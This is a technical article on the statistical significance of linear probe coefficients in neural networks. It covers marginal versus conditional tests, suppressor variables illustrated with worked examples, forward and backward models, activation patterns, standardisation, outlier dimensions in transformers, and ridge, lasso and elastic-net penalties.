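# Statistical significance of linear probe coefficients: how to tell when a large weight on a dimension reflects real structure

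## Probe coefficients and the claims made about them

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts some property of a text from the internal activity of a neural network processing that text. Researchers use probes to learn what information is available inside a network at a given stage. Many then pick out the largest weights the probe has learned and report that the property is located in the matching parts of the network. Whether a large weight can support such a report is a statistical question, and the answer depends on exactly what the researcher is claiming.

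When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each entry is a dimension, which many papers call a neuron. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 768 dimensions per layer. Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model, has 10,240 neurons in the feedforward part of each of its 34 layers, or 348,160 in all. To build a probe, a researcher runs the model over labelled examples, saves the activation vectors, and fits a linear classifier or regression that predicts the label from them, without changing the model's own weights.

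*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probing to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists train linear classifiers on brain scans. A voxel averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can read every activation in an artificial network exactly. The same work describes a typical application by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones and found that the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B gave the best predictions.

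### What a coefficient measures

Most probes for yes-or-no labels are logistic regressions. For one layer of BERT the equation is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

Here p is the probability that the label is 1 (say, that a verb is in the past tense), each x is the activation of one dimension, b is a constant, and each w is a coefficient. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds, so the left-hand side is the log-odds. Fitting the probe means choosing the constant and coefficients that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large coefficients. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses activation vectors from current open models and minimises the average prediction error plus a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients.

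A coefficient is the change in log-odds when its dimension rises by one unit and the other dimensions stay fixed. If the coefficient is 0.7, one extra unit of activation roughly doubles the odds, since e^0.7 is about 2. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. A predicted probability of 20% (odds of 0.25) rises to about 33%, 50% rises to about 67%, and 95% rises to about 97%.

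The size of a coefficient also depends on the unit of its variable. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* gives a medical example in which the coefficient of age in a model of mortality is 0.05, so each extra year multiplies the odds of death by 1.05. Forty extra years multiply the odds by about 7.4. Activations, unlike age, have no natural unit, so we can't tell whether a raw coefficient of 0.7 is large without knowing how much the dimension varies.

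### Why researchers want answers for single dimensions

A probe that predicts well shows that a layer as a whole carries some information, but researchers often want to know about individual neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, give three reasons for studying them: to control the model's output, to remove unnecessary parameters, and to gain general scientific knowledge of the model. Monitoring is another reason, since a warning system that reads only a few dozen neurons takes little compute to run.

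In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. They had models answer trivia questions, measured how much each feedforward neuron contributed to the answer, and fitted a logistic probe with a penalty that forces most coefficients to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive coefficients, fewer than one in a thousand, "H-Neurons". In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier restricted to these neurons correctly classified 76.9% of trivia answers, compared with 62.0% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented entities, however, the classifier using the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for the one using random neurons.

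*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) applies the same reasoning to editing, targeting sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers trained probes on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second model that re-expresses activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Most coefficients were near zero, and the researchers used the few extreme ones to choose which neurons to retrain. In contrast, probes on the raw activations of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had coefficients that formed a single cluster with no outliers.

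*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) argues that single neurons in a feedforward layer are more likely to be meaningful on their own because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The residual stream has no such step, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one of its dimensions. One could rotate the space and fit an equally good probe with entirely different coefficients. It is therefore worth asking whether a single dimension of the residual stream is a sensible unit before testing whether it matters.

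### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A probe has hundreds or thousands of coefficients and a limited number of examples, so some coefficients will be large by chance. To account for this, a significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is no effect, and the researcher works out what the data would look like if it were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct.

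By convention, researchers choose a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at or below it. If the null hypothesis is true, a significant result is a false positive, and with a cut-off of 0.05 this happens in 5% of such tests. A test's power is the probability that it will reject the null hypothesis when a real effect of a stated size exists, so a test with 80% power misses that effect one time in five.

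A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test are true. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, and Greenland and colleagues stress that it does not even show which assumption failed. Ten thousand words from two hundred documents are not ten thousand independent observations, and a formula that treats them as independent can give a tiny p-value when there is no real effect. Testing the largest of 768 coefficients as if it had been the only candidate can also produce a tiny p-value without a real effect. A large p-value does not show that a dimension is irrelevant, because there may be too little data to detect an effect.

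### Three claims behind one large coefficient

Suppose dimension 412 gets the largest coefficient in a probe for verb tense. A researcher might take this as evidence for any of three claims, one of which can be true without the others. The first is that activations in this dimension differ between past and present verbs, which is a marginal association. The second is that the dimension helps predict tense even when the probe has all the other dimensions, which is a conditional association. The third and boldest is that the network itself uses the dimension when it produces a verb.

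**Association with the label.** The null hypothesis is that the dimension's activation is statistically independent of the label, so past-tense and present-tense verbs have the same distribution of values. The researcher can test this without a probe by comparing the average activation for each tense or computing the correlation between the activation and the label.

**Need, given the other dimensions.** The null hypothesis is that a dimension adds no information about the label once all the others are known. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Panning for Gold* that, in a logistic regression, this is equivalent to the dimension having a true coefficient of zero. With the other dimensions held fixed, changing this one multiplies the odds by e raised to the coefficient times the change in activation. If the dimension adds no information, the odds cannot change, so the coefficient must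 be zero.

The proof assumes that no dimension can be predicted perfectly from the others. Candès and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. One variable is normally distributed, and a second indicates whether the first is positive. Both can have a coefficient of 1 in the true equation, even though the second adds no information once the first is known.

The proof also assumes that the logistic equation correctly describes the data. This assumption fails in another of their examples, where the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. A linear probe with one coefficient per coin would give both a weight of zero, apart from noise, and a researcher relying on those weights would wrongly discard both coins as irrelevant.

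In real networks, one null can hold while the other fails, mostly because dimensions are correlated. If two dimensions carry nearly the same signal, both are associated with the label, but removing either one barely affects the probe. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search for H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B on three question sets. The detection result held up, but 19 of the 22 neurons their probes selected had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one other neuron, so the probes could well have selected different neurons. Conversely, a suppressor, which is a dimension with no association of its own with the label, can have a large coefficient because it cancels noise in another dimension.

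The right null hypothesis depends on the purpose. Candès and colleagues think marginal tests are the wrong choice when variables are correlated, because every variable that tracks an important one counts as a discovery. They concede that geneticists have a reason to accept such variables, which usually lie close on the genome to the variant that matters. Neighbouring indices in an activation vector don't imply any such closeness, so that reason doesn't carry over well to probes. Association may still be enough for someone building a monitor, but a claim that the concept is located in this dimension and not in its correlates needs at least the conditional test.

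No test on recorded activations can settle whether the network uses a dimension, however small the p-value. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) defines one variable as a cause of another if setting the first to different values from outside changes the distribution of the second. The paper then works through what marginal and conditional associations imply about causes. When the label is a response, such as a movement that follows the brain activity, a feature can be associated with it both marginally and conditionally without being a cause, because an unrecorded third factor may drive both the feature and the response.

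Weichwald and colleagues' distinction between stimulus and response also applies to language models. Tense, truth and grammaticality are usually properties of the input, so an association between an activation and one of these labels may show that the input affects the activation, but not how the activation affects the output. The H-Neuron probe predicts hallucination, which is a property of the output. Weichwald and colleagues describe this as the weaker case, because even a perfect association identifies only a possible cause.

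A probe can extract information from a network that has no learned mechanism for using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an extreme case, an experiment on a BERT network with entirely random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe for positive or negative sentiment still reached an accuracy above the trivial level. The paper's term for the general error is "estimand/claim mismatch", which means that a researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another.

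Trained networks show a milder form of it. Antverg and Belinkov compared several ways of ranking the neurons of a multilingual BERT. The ranking whose top few neurons gave the most accurate probes generally had the weakest effect on the model's predictions when the researchers modified its top neurons. For Spanish gender in the last layer, modifying 110 neurons from that ranking turned 16% of predictions into the same word with the wrong gender. Modifying 60 neurons from a ranking by simple differences between class averages did this to 35% of predictions. A claim that the model uses a dimension therefore needs an intervention, which means overwriting the activation, leaving the rest of the computation alone, and seeing whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

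### Significance and size of effect

Even with the right null hypothesis and a sound test, significance is a poor guide to importance. Suppose a dimension has a correlation of 0.01 with the label in a dataset of 100,000 independent examples. The test statistic z is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of examples, or about 3.2. This gives a p-value of about 0.002, which would usually be called highly significant. But the dimension explains only 0.01% of the variance (the square of the correlation). If the label is balanced and the activations are roughly bell-shaped, a classifier using only this dimension would be right about 50.4% of the time.

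The same correlation gives a z of about 0.3 with 1,000 examples, which is not significant, and a z of 10 with a million, even though the network hasn't changed. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, simulated this problem for medical data with ten predictors. Two had meaningful effects, two had trivial effects, and two had no effect but shared a hidden common factor with the outcome. At 1,000 observations, only the meaningful predictors were consistently highly significant, but at a million, the trivial and spurious ones looked almost as convincing.

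Power calculations use the same arithmetic to find the sample size needed to detect a given effect. *From big associations to big practices*, on the search for links between brain structure and personality, plots how steeply the required sample grows as the effect shrinks. By the standard formula, 80% power takes about 3,100 examples for a correlation of 0.05, about 19,600 for 0.02 and about 78,500 for 0.01. Personality researchers rarely have that many brain scans, but probing researchers can easily have that many words, so their tests will often detect effects too small for any practical purpose.

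The obvious remedy is to report the effect size with a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. In the example above, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.004 to 0.016, which is too weak a correlation to justify the label "tense neuron". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds that people who see intervals are less likely to state flatly that an effect does or doesn't exist, though they still often overstate how certain the interval is.

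Interventions need the same scrutiny. When Cavus and colleagues switched off nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia questions fell 2.4 percentage points, from 49.6% to 47.2% (p < 0.001). Switching off random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%, so about one point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons. The p-value is for the comparison with the untouched model, not for that one-point difference. Accuracy also ought to have risen, not fallen, if the selected neurons drive hallucination.

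### The order of work

Testing a claim about a coefficient takes several steps, and an error in an early one spoils those that come after.

1. Decide which of the claims is at stake, and write down its null hypothesis before looking at the coefficients.
2. Check whether the dimension carries the signal itself or only helps the probe to read it elsewhere.
3. Put the dimensions on a common scale and choose the penalty.
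4. Compute a standard error and a p-value for the coefficient, and see whether they survive shuffled labels and resampled data.
5. Correct for the number of dimensions tested.
6. Compare the result with what the same procedure finds in noise features, arbitrary labels and untrained networks.
7. Test the selected dimensions on fresh data, and intervene on them if the claim is about use.

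## When a dimension without the signal gets a large coefficient

A dimension that doesn't carry the concept can still have a large, highly significant and accurately estimated coefficient. It may be a suppressor, which gets its weight only because it cancels noise in other dimensions.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) illustrate the problem using two channels of a brain recording. The first channel contains the signal of interest and a distractor, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second contains only the distractor, so x₂ = d. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves only the signal, so the best possible weights are (1, −1). The second channel's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though that channel contains no signal.

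The same thing can happen in a language model. Suppose dimension 412 is higher for past-tense verbs but also rises with a word's position in the text, while dimension 97 rises only with position. If tense is unrelated to position, dimension 97 can't predict tense on its own. A good tense probe will still give it a negative weight, to remove the effect of position from dimension 412. A list of "tense neurons" based on the largest coefficients may well include dimension 97.

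Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by correcting blood pressure for age, and age then looks like a risk factor. They also point out that in cases like the two channels above, the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor, because the subtraction removes it completely. It is then unclear what it means to say the model "uses" the feature.

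### The second example, worked in full

A channel without the signal can also get a positive weight, and a larger one than the channel with the signal. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, two classes have normally distributed data with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Both classes have covariance matrix Σ, with rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), so x₂ has the same distribution in each. In their sample, x₂ had a correlation of 0.04 with the label, compared with 0.83 for x₁.

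If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best classifier is linear, with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses these weights, which are also the true coefficients of a logistic probe on these data.

1. The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063.
2. The inverse has rows (0.15, 0.30) and (0.30, 1.02), each divided by 0.063.
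3. The difference between the class means is (3, 0). Multiplying the inverse by it gives (0.45, 0.90) / 0.063, or about (7.1, 14.3).

The weights are thus in the ratio 1 to 2, with the larger one on the channel that carries no signal.

The factor of 2 comes from the noise. Within each class, x₁ and x₂ tend to move in opposite directions, and the slope for predicting the noise in x₁ from x₂ is −0.30 / 0.15 = −2. When x₂ is one unit above its mean, x₁ is on average two units too low, and adding 2x₂ corrects for this. The correction reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. x₁ alone classifies about 93% of cases correctly, and the two channels together classify about 99% correctly.

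The coefficient of x₂ is large partly because x₂ varies much less than x₁. When both channels are put on a common scale, the coefficient of x₂ is about 43% of the coefficient of x₁, which is still far from zero.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general formula for two such features:

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

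Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The suppressor's weight is zero only if c is zero or x₁ has no noise. Otherwise, the ratio grows without limit as s₂ approaches zero.

### Why a significance test does not catch the problem

In the worked example, x₂ has no marginal association with the label, but it does have a conditional one given x₁. Wilming and colleagues explain that x₁ has two independent causes, the label and the noise, which become dependent once x₁ is known. In the first example, suppose the signal is either 1 or −1 and x₁ equals 1. We can then use x₂ to tell whether the signal is 1 and the distractor is 0, or the signal is −1 and the distractor is 2.

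The true logistic coefficient of x₂ is therefore about 14.3, so a valid test should reject the null hypothesis that it equals zero. More data only brings the estimate closer to 14.3 and makes the p-value smaller. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the dimensions, have the same limitation because they are also used to test for conditional association. Both methods correctly test whether x₂ adds information once x₁ is known, but a significant result is not evidence that x₂ carries the signal.

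Haufe and colleagues confirmed this in a larger simulation, with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid and 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each. They placed the signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a much stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right. Logistic regression consistently gave large weights to the upper right corner, which had no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have been statistically significant in a test against zero. Penalising the weights made them resemble the true signal more closely but did not remove the spurious weights in the upper right corner.

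Removing a dimension and measuring the loss of accuracy doesn't identify a suppressor either. In the worked example, a probe without x₂ is about six percentage points less accurate. Wilming and colleagues show mathematically that permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the predictions worsen, also assigns importance to the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated.

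### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction in which a model runs. A forward model describes how the data arise from the signal:

x = a · s + noise

The vector a is the activation pattern, and each entry gives the strength and sign of the signal in one dimension. A linear probe is a backward model, which instead estimates the signal from the data as a weighted sum of the dimensions, ŝ = w · x. Its weights both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and you can't tell from a single weight how much of it serves each purpose. A weight's sign can even be the opposite of the dimension's true relation to the concept.

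A researcher can convert any linear probe into a forward model. The model has the form x = a · ŝ + noise (with all variables centred at zero), and the noise must be uncorrelated with the probe's output ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ makes the noise term vanish and leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = a · Var(ŝ). The activation pattern is therefore

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ) = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the whole dataset, with both classes pooled. Each entry of a is the slope from a simple regression of one dimension on the probe's output.

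In the worked example, the gap between the class means adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, so Σₓ has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying it by the weights (1, 2) gives 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67 for the first channel and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for the second. Dividing by the variance of the probe's output, which is also 2.67, gives an activation pattern of exactly (1, 0), so the suppressor's entry is zero.

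For LDA and ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is always proportional to the difference between the class means, so the researcher could have compared each dimension's average activation in the two classes without training a probe. Such a probe predicts better than any single dimension, but as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, its pattern shows no more about where the signal is than comparing the dimensions one at a time. With a penalty or a logistic probe, the pattern is no longer exactly proportional to the difference in means.

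In the 64-channel simulation, the activation patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true signal pattern, compared with 0.44 for the unpenalised weights. The channels' covariances with the label matched the true pattern equally well, but their correlations with the label matched it less well (0.87) because the distractor adds variance in the upper left corner, which lowers the correlations there. For the same reason, a marginal test can miss a dimension that carries both the signal and a lot of noise, unless there is plenty of data.

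*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) used the same design to compare many methods of explaining model predictions. It scored each method on how well it told signal pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while activation patterns approached 1 when the signal was strong.

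If a probe's output still contains a lot of noise, dimensions that carry the noise will show up in its pattern, so it makes sense to check the probe's accuracy on fresh data before interpreting the pattern.

### Activation patterns in neural networks

Researchers often represent a concept in an image classifier by a concept activation vector, a direction that points from the activations of images without the concept to those of images with it. They usually take this direction from the weights of a linear classifier. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the activation pattern instead, which is found by regressing each dimension on the concept label. For a yes-or-no label, each regression slope is the difference between the class means in that dimension.

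To compare the two, they planted artificial concepts in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how each image's activations changed. In every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, the pattern-based vector was closer to this change than the classifier weights were, although the classifier weights better separated images with the concept from images without it. The comparison somewhat favours patterns, because the change used as the standard is also a difference between activations with and without the concept.

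A second experiment is more convincing because it tests the vectors in use. Pahde and colleagues trained networks not to rely on the timestamp, using each kind of vector to specify what the network should ignore. They then measured how much of the network's decision an attribution method assigned to the timestamp. In VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based vector, but only to 54% with the best classifier-based vector. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, neither kind of vector changed the share by more than about three percentage points.

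*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in language models. Logistic regression can miss the direction that represents truth. If another feature varies in the data and its direction overlaps with the truth direction, the probe tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. The paper proposes mass-mean probing instead, which uses the difference between the class means.

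Mass-mean probing also has a second version, which multiplies the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This is the LDA formula, so suppressors get nonzero weights again. In the worked example, the plain version would give (3, 0) and the corrected version would give weights in the ratio 1 to 2. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applies both versions, along with logistic regression, to Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone interpreting individual entries of a published "mass-mean" direction needs to know which version was used.

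Some recent work uses forward models from the start. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) regresses the activations of a Gemma 2 model on two properties of each statement, whether it is true and whether it is negated, and keeps the part due to truth. It leaves out the logistic probe because its direction depends on the choice of penalty. Well-designed data can help too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that taking the difference between matched examples, one with the behaviour and one without, cancels whatever they have in common.

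Activation patterns, however, pick up anything correlated with the concept. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed pattern-based vectors for 40 attributes of celebrity faces. Attributes that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, had similar vectors. Using the necktie vector to add a necktie to a generated face could also add a moustache and glasses.

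To fix this, they fit all the vectors together and penalize pairs that are not at right angles. This made the vectors almost perfectly orthogonal with little loss in their ability to detect the attributes, as long as the penalty was not too strong. But the method assumes that the network represents the concepts in orthogonal directions. If two of those directions overlap, forcing the vectors to be orthogonal will misrepresent at least one of the concepts.

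Patterns based on class means also miss concepts that depend on a combination of dimensions. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, construct an example with two hidden signals, where the label depends on whether the signals have the same sign. Two features each contain one signal plus or minus a distractor, and a third, the suppressor, contains only the distractor. None of the three features is associated with the label on its own. They approximate the classifier with a linear model around each data point and compute a pattern for that model. In their simulation, this reduced the suppressor's importance almost to zero, whereas several standard methods rated it as substantially important.

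### How often signal-free dimensions get large weights

The examples so far don't show how often a dimension without the signal gets a large coefficient. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that Haufe and colleagues chose special cases with a weak signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda took a resting recording from electrodes implanted in an epilepsy patient, kept 38 good channels and divided it into trials of two invented conditions. They then added an artificial signal to one condition, varying its strength and the number of channels that carried it.

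In two kinds of trained linear classifier, signal-free channels rarely ranked in the top ten by weight, especially when the signal was strong or spread over many channels. Testing each channel separately also flagged some signal-free channels when the signal was strong.

This is good evidence that large weights are often trustworthy, but the study did not vary the correlations between channels, as its authors acknowledge. Those correlations create suppressors. Signal strength does not appear in the formula for w₂ / w₁, which describes the ideal classifier, but it probably mattered in the simulations because the classifiers penalised large weights. Once a strong signal has separated the classes, cancelling more noise brings little benefit and the penalty discourages it. The ranking also averaged the weights of about a thousand time points per channel, which makes it more stable than a ranking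 of single coefficients.

Large weights are a reasonable guide to which dimensions carry the signal when the noise in signal-free dimensions is nearly uncorrelated with the noise in other dimensions, or when the signal is strong and the probe is penalised. The first condition is doubtful in language models. In the hallucination study by Cavus and colleagues, most of the selected neurons were strongly correlated with at least one other neuron.

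*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides some direct evidence from language models. It compares logistic regression directions with differences between class means, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. For compassion, the average similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

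Even when the similarity is 0.99, a dimension without the signal can have a large coefficient. Two unit vectors with that similarity differ by a vector of length about 0.14. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a typical entry of a unit vector is about 0.016. In the worst case, a single suppressor would account for the whole difference, and its coefficient would be about nine times the typical size. The safest check is to compute the activation pattern and compare it with the weights one dimension at a time.

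### Choosing between a marginal test and a test of the coefficient

Haufe and colleagues contrast two users of brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a function is located, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on classifier weights. An engineer building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs accurate predictions, and should keep any channel that improves them. The engineer is asking the conditional question, as is a researcher who wants to build a monitor from as few neurons as possible. Dropping a suppressor because it does not encode the concept would make the monitor worse.

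The conditional question can also be scientifically interesting. Weichwald and colleagues describe suppressors as features that "provide brain state context", and reject the view that they are a defect of classifiers. When the label is a property of the stimulus, a suppressor must either influence the features that respond to the stimulus or share a cause with them. Dimensions in the same layer of a network do not influence one another at a given word, so a suppressor there points to a shared cause earlier in the network.

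The right test depends on how the claim is worded. A claim that a dimension "carries", "encodes" or "responds to" a concept requires the marginal test, while a claim that "the probe needs it" requires a test of the coefficient. A claim that the concept is in this dimension and not just in its correlates requires both tests to reject the null, since a suppressor can pass the coefficient test but fail the marginal test.

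Running both tests is cheap, and the combination is informative:

| Marginal test | Test of the coefficient | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | The dimension carries information about the concept and adds to what the others provide |
| Rejects | Does not reject | The dimension carries information, but the others may already provide it |
| Does not reject | Rejects | The dimension is probably a suppressor |
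| Does not reject | Does not reject | There is no evidence of a linear relationship |

When both tests reject, the dimension may still carry only a little of the signal and get most of its weight because it cancels noise. A large coefficient suggests this if the dimension's entry in the activation pattern is tiny or has the opposite sign.

When only the coefficient is significant, the marginal association may be too weak for the sample to detect. With 1,000 independent examples, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.10, which is compatible with either a pure suppressor or a dimension that carries a weak signal. With 100,000 examples, the interval for the same correlation would be about 0.034 to 0.046, which would rule out a pure suppressor.

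## Scaling the dimensions and choosing the penalty

In the worked suppressor example, the second channel's coefficient was twice the first's in raw units but only 43% of the first's on a common scale, although both versions of the probe make the same predictions. A ranking of coefficients therefore depends on the units of the activations. In nearly all probes, it also depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

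### Units and standardisation

If we multiply every activation in dimension 412 by 10, a probe can still make exactly the same predictions with that dimension's coefficient divided by 10, because (w/10) × 10x = wx. Pahde and colleagues use this to prove that the best coefficient in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by exactly the factor by which the dimension grows. A coefficient of 0.7 becomes 0.07, and the dimension may fall out of the top ten even though it carries the same information.

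Activation patterns depend on units too, but in the opposite direction: multiplying a dimension by 10 also multiplies its entry by 10.

The usual remedy is standardisation, which means subtracting a dimension's mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s:

z = (x − m) / s

The coefficient of z is the raw coefficient times the standard deviation, w × s. It gives the change in log-odds when the dimension rises by one standard deviation. If dimension 412 has a raw coefficient of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised coefficient is 0.14. Dimension 97, with a raw coefficient of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 6, has a larger standardised coefficient of 0.30. Dividing each entry of an activation pattern by s ranks the dimensions by their correlation with the probe's output.

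A researcher can do this multiplication after fitting a probe without a penalty, but has to standardise the dimensions before fitting one with a penalty, because standardising then changes the probe itself. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs a weight of 10 to move the log-odds as far as a dimension with a standard deviation of 1 does with a weight of 1. A penalty on squared weights is 100 times as large for the weight of 10. A penalised probe on raw activations therefore favours high-variance dimensions, whatever they contain.

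Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) standardise for this reason in *RAPTOR*, a method for fitting logistic probes. They compute the means and standard deviations from the training examples only, so that no information leaks from the test set. They also add the direction the probe finds to the network's activations to change its behaviour, after dividing each weight by s to return to raw units. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes saving the means and standard deviations with each probe, since anyone reusing the coefficients will need them.

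According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier work trained probes directly on raw activations, without standardising them. The same paper points out that standardising cannot change whether a linear boundary can separate two classes, since every boundary in one set of units has an equivalent in the other. A probe's accuracy may therefore not reveal that its coefficients are on incomparable scales.

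### Outlier dimensions in transformers

Scaling matters in transformers because some dimensions vary much more than others. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four language models with 768 dimensions per layer (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and found that each had between one and five "rogue dimensions" with means far from zero and very high variance. In the last layer of XLNet, dimension 667 had an average activation of 180, while the other dimensions averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

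These few dimensions dominated the cosine similarity between activation vectors. Removing a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT left similarities between words that explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. Standardisation largely corrected this dominance and brought the similarities closer to human judgements in nearly every layer of every model.

The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. That makes them natural candidates for suppressors.

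Newer models can have even larger extremes. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 versions of recent open models on the same 5,000 texts. The largest activation was in the hundreds for some Qwen3.5 models and about 700,000 for Gemma3-27B-it. In their main comparison of 24 models, 20 had "massive activations", meaning values above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude for the same token. The maximum was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24. Model size alone did not predict the maximum, so researchers have to measure it for each model.

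Dropping such dimensions before fitting a probe may discard information the model uses. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting the rogue dimensions to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, but Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found larger effects in most of the eight newer models they tested. Each model had between 4 and 38 last-layer dimensions with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting the 38 in a Qwen model to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, whereas removing 38 random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. In most models these dimensions raised the probability of common words such as "the", so a probe may give them large weights only because its classes differ in word frequency.

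Standardisation can also cause problems when extreme values are rare. Suppose a dimension normally has a standard deviation of 1 but jumps to 10,000 on one token in a hundred. Its overall standard deviation is about 995, so dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation to about a thousandth of a unit. The standardised coefficient then mostly describes the extreme tokens, and a penalised probe can hardly use the ordinary variation.

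How often this happens depends on the model. Macocco and colleagues describe massive activations as limited to particular positions and tokens, such as punctuation, but *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they occur in every token's representation in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. If the value is nearly the same for every token, subtracting the mean removes it. If it occurs on only a few tokens, the researcher can leave those tokens out, provided the concept doesn't concern them, or use a measure of spread that ignores extremes, such as the interquartile range. A histogram of each high-variance dimension shows which case applies.

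### Three penalties

The three common penalties are easiest to compare in a linear regression, where the arithmetic is exact. Let f be the quantity to predict and n the number of examples. Each method chooses the weights that minimise one of these sums:

Ridge: Σ (f − w·x)² + λ Σ w²

Lasso: Σ (f − w·x)² + λ Σ |w|

Elastic net: Σ (f − w·x)² + λ₁ Σ |w| + λ₂ Σ w²

The first sum runs over examples and the others over dimensions. A larger λ means a stronger penalty. A logistic probe uses the same penalties but replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the observed labels are under the probe.

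If a standardised dimension is uncorrelated with all the others and has covariance c with the target, its weight without a penalty is c. Ridge reduces this to c / (1 + λ/n), so every weight shrinks by the same percentage. Lasso moves the weight towards zero by a fixed amount, λ/2n, and sets it to exactly zero if c is smaller than that. With λ/n = 0.1, ridge turns a weight of 0.80 into 0.73 and one of 0.04 into 0.036, while lasso turns them into 0.75 and 0. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* explains that lasso has an advantage for the most valuable variables because it shrinks them proportionally less.

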